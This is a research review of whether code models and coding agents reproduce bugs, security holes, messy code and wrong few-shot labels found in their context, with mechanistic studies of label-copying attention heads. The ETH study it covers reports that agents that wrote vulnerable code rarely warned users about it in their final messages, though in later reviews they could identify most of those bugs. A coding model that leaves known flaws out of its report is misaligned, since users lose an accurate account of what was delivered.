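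Models did worse in these places than in ordinary ones. GPT-4 wrote the exact correct line in 12.3 per cent of them, compared with 29.9 per cent for ordinary lines of the same kinds, mostly from the same files. But a human programmer had made a mistake in each of the 546 places, so they were probably difficult to begin with.

This experiment shows that models often repeat human mistakes. They may have memorized the mistakes in training, or the surrounding code may lead them to the same mistake. The experiment never compares a clean context with a flawed one, so it can't measure a quality gap between the two.

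### Memory or context?

Defects4J is old and public, so many models have been trained on its code. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) found that 80 per cent of it was in The Stack, a widely used collection of training code. In its tests, one CodeGen model correctly reproduced five-token sequences from the benchmark 82 per cent of the time, and CodeLlama 7B did so 64 per cent of the time.

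Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment for two models on ConDefects, a set of newer bugs from October 2021 to September 2023 that the models were less likely to have seen. The share of GPT-4o's buggy lines that exactly matched the historical bug fell from 82.6 per cent on Defects4J to about 21 per cent on ConDefects. Its exact corrections also fell, from 27.7 to 11.2 per cent of all its lines. Much of GPT-4o's exact copying of both bugs and corrections on Defects4J therefore seems to come from memory.

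Memorisation doesn't seem to explain Gemma's exact matches, because their share rose from 15 to about 19 per cent on the newer bugs. GPT-4o copied far less on the newer bugs but still wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones, 29.9 against 28.5 per cent, so the even split can't depend much on memorised bugs.

An earlier study further complicates the role of memory. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) gave three families of code models, Codex, CodeGen and PolyCoder, which have also been superseded, the code before 16,899 one-statement bugs in Java projects. The largest Codex model reproduced the known bug 4,452 times and the known correction 2,267 times. Programmers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI collected the training data, so one might expect Codex to have seen the corrected versions more often.

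Old versions can survive in copies of a project, though, and the bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted longer. Programmers took a median of 265 commits (saved changes to the project) to fix them, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fixed version. A bug that lasts longer has more time to spread into other copies. But it may also last longer because it looks right, which would make both people and models more likely to write it.

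*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) examined the role of training data more directly, testing models including StarCoder2 on bugs grouped by whether the training data contained the buggy version, the corrected one or both. The models wrote the buggy version more often than the correction in every group, even when the training data contained only the correction. The tendency was strongest when the training data contained only the bug.

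To isolate the effect of context, Jesse and colleagues kept the code to be completed the same and added a comment, written by another model, just before the place where the bug would occur. When the comment described the corrected code, the largest Codex model's number of bugs per correction fell from 1.96 to 1.03. The model's memory of the code had not changed, so the comment must have caused the drop, though it could have done so by giving away the answer.

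Jesse and colleagues therefore also tried comments that described the buggy code. Codex still improved, to 1.56 bugs per correction. They suggest that any relevant comment may lead the model to write like people who comment their code well. That would be quality matching that helps the user. But Codex also wrote more bugs in total, 6,072 instead of 4,452. The ratio improved only because corrections increased by a larger proportion, and both may have increased simply because the comment told Codex what the next line was about.

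The other models did worse with these comments. The largest CodeGen model went from 1.30 bugs per correction to 1.53, as expected if it followed the mistaken description. A comment about an unrelated part of the file would better test whether good commenting alone improves the code, since it could not reveal the next line.

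## Do coding agents copy the flaws of the codebase they work in?

In the completion experiments, researchers or an editor chose the code that the model saw, but a coding agent mostly chooses for itself. It starts from a short request and searches the project, and everything its tools return goes into the context.

### How a flaw gets into the context

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich published the full record of a run in which this led to a security hole. GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete a function in OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools. The missing code should build a new file's path by adding a two-byte identifier to the path of its parent directory, then increase the identifier until it finds a free one. The agent searched the project for similar functions and found one for another kind of card, MyEID. It wrote that this function had the same pattern, then copied the relevant lines, which never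 check whether the path has room for two more bytes. The project compiled but crashed on an input that triggers this bug.

In another run, the MyEID function contained the check. The agent again copied the lines, this time including the check and its error message, and the program did not crash. The agent worked in much the same way both times, and the security of its code depended on which version of the MyEID file it found.

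Some code editors also collect context automatically. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) reports that insecure patterns in a programmer's recent edits can carry over into the editor's next suggestion.

### Web applications with insecure neighbours

Sun and colleagues' experiment used 24 web applications, each in four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. For each task, the agent received a description and an exact specification of the interface, and wrote the application in a separate folder of a larger project. One application stores text templates and can import a template from a file on the server. If the code doesn't restrict the file path, users can read private files.

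The neighbouring folders held up to five finished applications, which the new application did not need in order to work. Each finished application could have at least one kind of security hole that the new one could also have. The researchers prepared patches that closed the holes in the finished applications, and removed the patches to get the insecure versions. Both versions passed all the functionality tests, so they differed only in security.

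A new application succeeded if it passed its own functionality tests and withstood a set of attacks. Three agents, running on GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every task three times in each condition, for 288 runs per agent per condition.

Every agent succeeded less often with insecure neighbours than with none. The drop was 2.1 percentage points for Opus 5, 4.5 for GLM 5.3 and 3.4 on average. For a single agent, 3.4 points is about 10 runs out of 288, which could easily be chance.

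Two further results make chance a less likely explanation. When the prompt told agents to follow the style of the existing services, GLM 5.3's drop doubled to 9.0 points. With the same instruction, all three agents did worse with five insecure neighbours than with one.

### Memory bugs in C and C++ projects

In the C and C++ experiment, agents filled gaps in existing projects, so they could not ignore the surrounding code.

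The tasks came from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write outside the memory it should use. Each bug comes with its historical fix and an input that triggers it. Sun and colleagues kept the 253 bugs that were fixed by changing only one function and had similar code elsewhere in the project. They reviewed about 50 of these by hand and chose 20, from five projects that include the video software FFmpeg.

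For each bug, they cut out the code around the fix and described what it should do, without mentioning the danger. They then made two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere contained the safety check and one where it did not. Five agents, now including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted each version five times, so every score is out of 100 runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 per cent of runs when the surrounding code was secure and in 42 per cent when it was insecure. This was the largest gap. The smallest was 25 points, and the average was 35.4.

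The gap is probably this large because the similar code is almost the answer. In the OpenSC task, the secure MyEID function shows the agent exactly which check to add. The 91 per cent score is therefore partly a result of the agent seeing the solution, and it does not measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol would do without an example. The researchers also selected bugs that had similar code nearby, so 35.4 points is not an estimate of the harm in ordinary programming work.

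The projects are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its runs, but the test environment had no network access. GLM 5.3's reasoning mentioned remembering the original code in 64 per cent of runs. A model has had the same training whichever version of the project it works in, so memorization alone can't explain the gap, though it could narrow the gap if the model has memorized the fix.

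### What instructions change

Each experiment also had versions with an extra sentence or two in the prompt. One version told agents to follow the structure and style of the existing code. Another told them to be careful with existing code and "don't bring in bugs from it". A third gave a general reminder to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities.

For the web applications, the instruction to follow the existing style made insecure neighbouring code more harmful and secure neighbouring code more helpful. Compared with no instruction, the warning about bugs removed the harm for Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

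With the warning, all three agents also gained less from secure neighbouring code than when they were following the existing style. They seem to have relied less on existing code in general, whereas an agent that could tell good code from bad would avoid the harm and keep the benefit.

The general security reminder helped a lot even without neighbours. It also reduced the harm from insecure neighbours, though all three agents still did worse with them than without them. Secure neighbours added little when agents had the reminder, perhaps because it had already led them to include the same checks.

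In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings was:

| Instruction | Gap across the five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or the general security reminder | 11 to 32 points |

The reminder narrowed the gap more than the warning did for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, but the warning worked better for the two GPT models.

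With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 91 to 100 per cent in secure surroundings and from 42 to 68 per cent in insecure ones. The second increase is better evidence of what the agent could do, because the insecure code was still there and the reminder did not mention the bug or include a fix. In the additional 26 per cent of runs that succeeded, the agent was able to write safe code without a safe example to copy, as the definition of quality matching requires. The remaining failures are harder to classify, because the agent avoided them only when the surrounding code contained the check.

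### Holes that don't fit the task

Sun and colleagues also gave agents neighbours whose only security holes were of kinds that the new application could not have. These holes should still make the new application less secure if agents infer from them that the programmers are careless. The agents were told to follow the existing style, which should make any effect easier to see. Security changed only slightly, improving for some agents and worsening for others.

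In a further test, the researchers introduced only one kind of vulnerability at a time into the neighbouring applications. That kind then became more common in the new applications, with little effect on how often the other kinds appeared. The largest increases were for badly protected credentials, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another user's browser.

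So the agents mostly copied specific omissions. A large general drop in care would have been visible, but a small one might not, because even relevant holes lowered scores by only a few points in this setting, and an effect a quarter of that size would be too small to distinguish from noise. The neighbouring code also gave only limited evidence of carelessness, since it worked correctly apart from the holes.

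### What agents find and say afterwards

The researchers questioned GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra after runs in which the agent's C or C++ code had the known bug. In one copy of the conversation, they asked the agent to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. In another copy, they asked why it had implemented the code this way. Because the copies were separate, neither answer could influence the other.

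On average, agents identified the exact bug in 69.9 per cent of reviews, from 64.2 per cent for Opus 5.5 to 75.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that the agents could find most of the bugs, which matters for deciding whether the failure is one of capability or alignment. But asking an agent about bugs already suggests that there may be one. The researchers didn't report how often agents find the same fault in safe code, so some of the correct answers may come from a habit of listing likely problems.

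The agents rarely mentioned the bug on their own. In its final message, Opus 5.5 warned the user about it in 11.8 per cent of the runs with vulnerable code, and Opus 5 did so in 5.9 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

In 76.5 per cent of explanations, the agents attributed their choice to following other code in the project, and the code they named had a similar vulnerability. These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the choice, because a model produces them afterwards, from a conversation that shows it opening one file and then writing nearly the same lines in another. Anyone reading that conversation could give the same reason. The agents were also asked only about vulnerable code, and they might give the same explanation for secure code.

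Changing the surrounding code while keeping the task fixed changed the results, which is better evidence that the code caused the bugs than the agents' own explanations are. In those explanations, agents usually present the copying as a deliberate decision to follow the project's conventions. In the OpenSC run, GPT-5.6 Sol gave this reason before it made the edit, so at least in that run it didn't invent the reason afterwards.

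### Flaws in code that never runs

Projects also contain code that programmers have switched off by turning it into a comment. The computer skips this code, but a model reads it too. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found such code in 85 per cent of 6,403 popular Python projects.

The researchers tested how commented-out defective code affects two programming tools, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and the tools were completing code rather than working as agents. The researchers took 1,000 files in which an automatic checker had found a defect. The code in one file, for example, opened an encrypted connection without specifying the protocol version, which can allow an outdated, insecure one. They cut out the defective code, put it back as a comment near the gap and had the tools fill the gap.

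When the context included commented-out defective code, the number of completions with the same defect rose by 21 to 25 per cent, depending on the tool and model, averaged over 11 positions for the comment. The largest increase was 58 per cent, from 416 to 658 completions in 1,000. Harmless commented-out code of the same length led to fewer defects, so the presence of a comment does not fully explain the increase.

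When Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of the commented-out code, defects still rose by 10 to 32 per cent. They conclude that the tools infer the rest of a defective pattern instead of merely copying it. But half a snippet can show the original programmer's approach, and the defect may follow from that approach.

The researchers also tried adding the instruction "Do not refer to the commented-out code." They report that it reduced defects by at most 21.84 per cent, which they call insufficient. But that percentage is of all defects, including those the tools produce with no comment in the file. The table compares the results with this no-comment baseline, for comments placed just below the gap.

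| Defective completions per 1,000 | No comment | Defective code in a comment | Comment plus instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 567 | 471 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 630 | 567 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 499 | 390 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 751 | 714 |

The instruction brought defects below the baseline for Cursor with GPT-4o. It removed a little over half of the added defects for Copilot with GPT-4o, and only about a quarter for the two tools with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models therefore vary a lot in how well they can ignore bad context on request.

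This experiment is a hard case for the tools because the comment is a flawed draft of the missing code, so it shows both what the code should do and a bad way to do it. A comment with a corrected version of the same code would have been a better comparison than unrelated code, since it would reveal just as much about the task.

### Messy code that works

The flaws discussed so far are bugs and security holes. Much real code works correctly but is hard to read, with functions hundreds of lines long, unclear names and repeated logic. If agents infer a general level of care from their context, code like this should lead them to make more mistakes.

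Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared clean and messy versions of six Java and Python projects. For three projects, they started with clean code and had agents make it messier, for example by duplicating logic and merging small functions into large ones. For the other three, they had agents clean up messy code. The two versions of each project had to behave the same and pass the same or nearly the same tests. SonarQube, a program that checks code against a set of rules, found 94 problems in the clean version of one project and 2,825 in the messy version.

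Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than any in the ETH study, attempted 33 tasks ten times each in clean code and ten times each in messy code. It passed 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests in the clean code and 92.1 per cent in the messy code, so cleanliness made no real difference to correctness.

Clean code did reduce the agent's work. The agent read 7.1 per cent fewer tokens, wrote 8.5 per cent fewer, and returned to files it had already edited 34 per cent less often. In one task, the messy version had two functions of several hundred lines each, which the clean version divided into short functions with clear names. In the clean version, the agent could search for the right place to edit, and it used 35 per cent fewer input tokens.

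These savings are less certain than the result for correctness. Across repeated runs of the same task in the same code, the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. Excluding six simple control tasks, agents used fewer input tokens in the clean version on 16 tasks and more on 11. Most of the saving came from tasks that involved several parts of a project.

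Both authors work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and benefits if clean code turns out to matter. They also chose the projects, built both versions and wrote the tasks. This is a reason for some caution about the token savings, but less so about the pass rates, where they found no advantage for clean code.

The unchanged pass rate is evidence against a strong general effect, in which signs of carelessness make an agent write worse code of every kind. This is consistent with the ETH study, where irrelevant security holes had a weak effect. However, the pass rate was already above 90 per cent, which left little room for clean code to raise it. The difference also varied between projects, from 6.5 points in favour of messy code to 5.0 in favour of clean code. The pass-rate comparison could therefore have missed an effect of a few points.

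The study also could not detect the most obvious kind of quality matching. Hidden tests check what a program does, so untidy code passes them as readily as tidy code. Trivedi and Schmitt didn't run SonarQube on the agents' code, so the agents may have written messier code in the messy projects without failing any more tests.

### Agents that build on their own code

As agents write more of a project, more of the code they read will be their own. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to code quality when an agent repeatedly extends the same program. The benchmark has 36 programming problems with three to eight stages each. In one, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, and later has to add support for other languages and more complex search patterns. Each stage begins with a new conversation, so the agent can learn about its earlier work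 only from the code.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 per cent of the stages. The researchers also used two measures of quality that ignore whether the code works. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. It rose between the first and last stage in 75.5 per cent of the attempts. Structural erosion, which rose in 77 per cent, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions:

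erosion = total mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ total mass of all functions,

where a function's mass is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function. It starts at 1, and each "if" adds another.

In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first, it used a standard library to read the user's options. By the end, it used its own code instead, with two nearly identical blocks for each of seven options.

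This could have happened even if the agents didn't match the quality of their earlier code. Suppose a program has two functions of 25 lines, with complexities of 10 and 5. Neither is above 10, so erosion is zero. If the agent adds one more "if" to the first function, its complexity becomes 11 and its mass about 55, out of a total of about 80. Erosion rises to 69 per cent. An agent that always adds new features to existing functions will push more and more of them over the limit, even if it works the same way at every stage.

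Duplication can build up in the same way, because a larger program has more code to duplicate. Duplication grew by 96 per cent, while the density of wasteful patterns, the closest of these measures to the quality of individual lines, grew by only 0.3 per cent. If bad code made agents write even worse code at each stage, that density should have risen more. Agents that match their context would keep it steady, but so would agents with fixed habits.

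A prompt that warned against verbose and overcomplicated code lowered average erosion by 34 to 58 per cent in three GPT models. Quality still usually declined about as fast as without the prompt, although it improved over time for GPT 5.4. The agents received the prompt at every stage, so their later code may have been cleaner because of the prompt, the cleaner code they had started with, or both. Giving the prompt only at the first stage would help separate the two effects.

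Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' programs with the histories of 473 human-run Python projects. Per step, verbosity rose about seven times as fast in the agents' programs, and erosion about five times as fast. But each agent step added a whole new set of features, while the human steps varied in size. The researchers randomly sampled up to 30 saved changes from each human project's history and counted the stretch between two of them as a step, however much work it contained. So we can't tell how agents and humans compare for equal amounts of new work.

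The simplest explanation for most of the decline is that agents keep adding to the existing code and seldom reorganise it. This makes the program worse even if each addition is no worse than the last.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents do worse when they build on their own code than on human developers' code. Their paper, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of real Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own.

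Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code. In one case, an agent's first change split its input into lines incorrectly. The agent reused that logic in the next task and failed, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points failed tests from earlier tasks. When the agents' code passed all those tests and had not already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better with their own code (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

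The harm therefore came mainly from existing faults, not from working code with an awkward structure. Copying may explain part of it, as with the split lines. But most of the later tasks built on or changed earlier behaviour, so an agent often had to repair an old fault before the new feature could work. That extra difficulty can make an agent fail even if it isn't matching the quality of the existing code.

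Pan and colleagues measured whether the new code worked, as did Trivedi and Schmitt. Neither group tested whether agents write tidier code in a tidy project. That would require giving agents the same task in a tidy and an untidy version of a project, then measuring the quality of only the new lines. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to have agents redo old fixes in real projects and compare their quality with that of the human fixes. Their design varies who writes the code but not the quality of the existing code, so it won't show whether that quality affects what agents write.

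## What happens when the worked examples in a prompt are wrong?

Wrong demonstrations are easier to study than a codebase, which can affect an agent in so many ways at once that it is hard to tell what the agent took from it. In a classification task, each demonstration ends in a short label, and researchers can change the label while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### Correct, random and flipped labels

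In few-shot classification, the prompt lists several labeled texts and ends with an unlabeled one for the model to label. Suppose the task is to say whether restaurant reviews are positive or negative, and the last one reads "I'd happily go back."

| Review in the prompt | Correct label | Random label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was wonderful." | positive | positive | negative |
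| "We waited an hour and left." | negative | positive | positive |
| "Best meal I've had all year." | positive | negative | negative |
| "The fish was cold." | negative | negative | positive |

The random labels come from coin tosses, so about half are right and they follow no rule. The flipped labels are all wrong, but they follow a rule, which is to swap the two words.

If the right answer is still "positive", a model that ignores the labels does equally well with all three sets. If the labels merely confuse the model, its score drops to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. A model can score far below that only if it has learned the swap. The small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave the flipped label about 52 per cent of the time on two sets of film reviews, which looks more like confusion than learning.

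Following flipped labels can also be what the user wants. A restaurant might mark complaints as "positive" because they need a reply. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) set a similar task, where the model had to answer "no" if a series of steps led back to the start and "yes" if it didn't. Models given only the demonstrations did poorly. A low score under flipped labels is therefore quality matching only if the user meant the labels in their ordinary sense. Random labels are less ambiguous because they don't define another task.

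### Two early results that seem to conflict

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on as many as 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt.

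Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings tested. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which labels to choose from.

A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that large models do learn from the labels, even wrong ones. Their prompts had 16 demonstrations for each label, and they flipped a growing share of the labels until all were wrong. Averaged over six two-label tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Small models changed little, and the GPT-3 models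 dropped at most to about the level of guessing.

When the labels in the examples were flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31 per cent, but Flan-PaLM, which had extra training on following instructions, never fell clearly below 50. This training made models more resistant to labels that contradicted their ordinary meaning, but also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model. However, text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels even though it had also had instruction training, so such training doesn't reliably prevent this.

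### Why both results can be true

The two studies mostly don't conflict, because they tested different kinds of labels. Flipped labels give a model a consistent wrong rule to follow, but random labels don't. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the classification score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no demonstrations.

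Also, on many of the classification datasets, several of their models did not do significantly better than guessing when they predicted the label directly, so bad labels could hardly make them worse.

The scoring may also hide some harm. The hidden-quality account predicts that demonstrations from a careless annotator will make the model less certain of the right label. But these studies count an answer as correct whenever the right label is the most probable one. A model whose confidence in the right label falls from 95 to 55 per cent gets the same score, although it would answer wrongly 45 per cent of the time if its answers were sampled.

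Random labels do more damage in some prompts than in others. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) chose demonstrations that resembled the test text, as many applications do, and found that random labels then lowered accuracy considerably on almost all datasets. The number of demonstrations also matters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports that a model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

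### Reading the answer before the last layer

These experiments show only the models' final answers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked inside the models to see where wrong demonstrations take effect. They tested 11 models, all now old, on 14 text-classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations per prompt. In their main test, every example of a class had the same wrong label, so all the sports stories in a set of news articles might be labeled "business".

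With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 points less accurate after these wrong labels than after correct ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points, much more than the small losses in the 2022 study. As the number of wrong demonstrations grew, GPT-J also chose the particular wrong label that the prompt had paired with the class more often, so it was copying the error, not just making more mistakes.

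A language model processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and a final step converts the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token. The researchers applied that final step to the lists from earlier layers. This method, called the logit lens, shows which label the model would choose if it stopped at a given layer.

In the early layers, correct and wrong demonstrations led to similar accuracy. After what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct demonstrations but fell with wrong ones. They call this drop "overthinking". In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Stopping after layer 16 gave better answers than running all 28 layers on all but one dataset.

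They then switched off parts of the later layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token separately. An attention head gives every earlier token a weight and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token.

| Average accuracy | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, whole model | 54.2% | 65.5% | 61.7% |
| Wrong labels, whole model | 42.0% | 37.4% | 45.2% |
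| Wrong labels, late layers off | 44.6% | 47.7% | 46.1% |
| Wrong labels, only late attention heads off | 46.1% | 47.6% | 44.4% |
| Wrong labels, only late MLPs off | 42.9% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, switching off the late attention heads recovered about 10 of the 28 lost points, nearly as much as switching off the late layers entirely. Switching off the late MLPs made almost no difference. This suggests that information the heads bring from the demonstrations contributes to the loss.

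The evidence is much weaker for GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three. Removing its late layers gained less than one point, which is within the margin of error, and removing only the late heads gained nothing. Even in GPT-J, most of the loss remained, so the middle layers did not contain the right answer for every question.

### The heads that copy wrong labels

Researchers already knew of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "0" followed "Llama" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "0" more likely after the next "Llama". Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with labels. In their toy task, the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. If the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", such a head should attend to those labels when the model reaches "beet", and make "sport" more likely.

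They gave each head a score:

score = attention to the labels of same-class examples − (attention to the labels of other examples) ÷ (number of labels − 1).

With three labels, a head that puts 60 per cent of its attention on the labels of other plants and 20 per cent on the remaining labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads 90 per cent of its attention evenly over the labels of all three classes scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0. High-scoring heads appeared mostly after the critical layer.

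The researchers removed the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total, by setting their outputs to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations by an average of 38.9 per cent over the 14 datasets, and accuracy after correct demonstrations fell only slightly. Removing five random heads barely helped. Halawi and colleagues called the five heads false induction heads because they also directly promoted the wrong labels they attended to. The researchers had identified these heads using only the toy task, which makes the improvement on real datasets more convincing.

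Removing the heads helped less when the demonstrations mixed right and wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, it closed only 15 per cent of the gap on average. Mixed labels are probably closer to what a careless person would write.

A model that copies wrong labels may have learned a harmless new naming scheme, with "negative" as the name for good reviews. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". The middle layers no longer did better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that the truth of the original labels matters. But the meaning of "A" can only be learned from the demonstrations, so the result doesn't rule out a model that first works out the ordinary label and then applies a new naming scheme.

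### Do newer models show the same pattern?

In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) found the same late drop in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on eight classification tasks. They used it to build a safeguard in which the model stops at the first layer where it is confident enough. If no layer is, the model gives the answer it would give with no demonstrations. The user sets how much worse the average result may be than answering without demonstrations.

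The safeguard stayed within those limits, but on some tasks this meant losing part of the benefit of good demonstrations. The researchers also had to prevent the model from stopping in the first half of its layers, where its predictions were often confident but wrong, so early layers are not generally more accurate than late ones.

Copying can become extreme when all the demonstrations have the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small base models animal descriptions to label, along with eight demonstrations all labelled "cat". When the right answer was "dog", accuracy was 12 per cent or lower, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the demonstration labels were balanced. A user could reasonably want this behaviour, since eight "cat" labels may mean that the answer is always "cat".

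In one of these models, Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured "dog" almost 100 per cent of the time, and the later layers reversed this. Liu takes this to mean that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. But "dog" was the right answer to every question in this test, so layers that always favoured "dog", regardless of the question, would also have scored 100 per cent.

Liu found stronger evidence that attention is responsible by replacing the outputs of three attention layers in Pythia-1B with those from a prompt with correct labels. This restored 98 per cent of the lost probability of "dog". But setting the outputs of the most important heads to zero did not help, and it made the model worse after balanced demonstrations. The heads seem to promote both right and wrong labels, and other heads can take over when these are set to zero.

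Two instruction-trained models also copied the repeated label when they received the examples as plain text. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's gap shrank to 18 points when the examples were in the chat format it was trained on. The other model behaved differently, so it is unclear how much the chat format protects assistants in general.

These label-copying heads also don't explain every kind of copying from context. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified the ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributed most to carrying a user's opinion into the answer, and none of them met the standard criteria for an induction head.

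### When "1 + 1 = 3" is a rule

Removing false induction heads might be a fix, but similar heads can also help a model learn something new. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". These sums are wrong as ordinary arithmetic but correctly demonstrate a new operation, "add the numbers, then add one", which makes the next answer 7.

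All six models tested could learn this operation, and their accuracy rose with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples. In the main test, the right answer never appeared as an answer in the examples, so the models could not succeed by copying a number.

The researchers traced the extra "+1" through Gemma 2 9B by running it on ordinary sums and on the altered ones, then moving the outputs of selected parts from one run to the other. Their account of how it works has three steps:

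1. While reading "1+1=3", some heads register that the answer differs from the 2 that the model expected.
2. When the model reaches "3+3=", other heads carry that difference forward. Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads.
3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum, 6, to give 7.

Each function induction head contributes part of the change. For example, one makes the next number up more likely, and another makes the original sum less likely.

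With 16 examples, Gemma got 86 per cent of the altered sums right. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs from ordinary addition, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

Replacing the outputs of the same six heads also lowered accuracy on a simple cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, and on addition in base 8, where 25 + 16 = 43. In base 8, though, the model often failed to adjust the digits when it needed to, so the heads provided only a crude shortcut.

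Ye and colleagues warn that removing such heads to make a model more truthful could also remove useful abilities. They didn't test the heads that the 2023 study removed from GPT-J, so we don't know how much ability that removal would take away. But the worry is reasonable, because both kinds of head take a surprising relation from the examples and apply it to a new question. The equation "2+2=5" alone doesn't show whether the user made a mistake or invented an operation, so a better repair would have to use other evidence of what the user wants, such as the instructions.

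### Wrong labels in current commercial models

Bodner (2026) tested wrong labels on much newer systems in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*. Decision models are commercial services that estimate how likely each answer on a given list is to be the right one for a text. One service in the study, from OpenAI, shares its base model with the chat model gpt-6-luna. For each text, software added the most similar labelled examples from a pool.

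When 30 per cent of the examples in the pool had wrong labels that were easy to confuse with the right ones, accuracy fell by 7.0 points for the main service, TypeSafe's Jev, and by an average of 12.6 points for six others. Four of those six were less accurate than they were with no examples.

Bodner also tested whether the harm came from adding wrong labels or from losing right ones. Jev's score fell 13.1 points less when the affected examples were deleted than when they were given wrong labels, so most of the harm came from the wrong labels. Errors did more harm when they all used the same wrong label than when they were spread over several, as the earlier difference between flipped and random labels would suggest. The six other services scored a further 2.8 to 10.1 points lower when the errors shared one label.

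Examples with a few errors can still help. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, Jev scored 8.1 points higher than with no examples.

The gpt-6-luna chat model showed the same pattern on the one dataset where Bodner tested it. Bodner read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so the test doesn't show what happens when an assistant reasons before it answers.

### Wrong reasoning

A demonstration can also include the steps that lead to its answer, and either the steps or the answer may be wrong. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of error on school mathematics problems in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*. They either kept the reasoning and replaced the final answer with a random number, or kept the answer and swapped the operators in the steps, such as plus for minus. They used open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which are much less capable than current ones.

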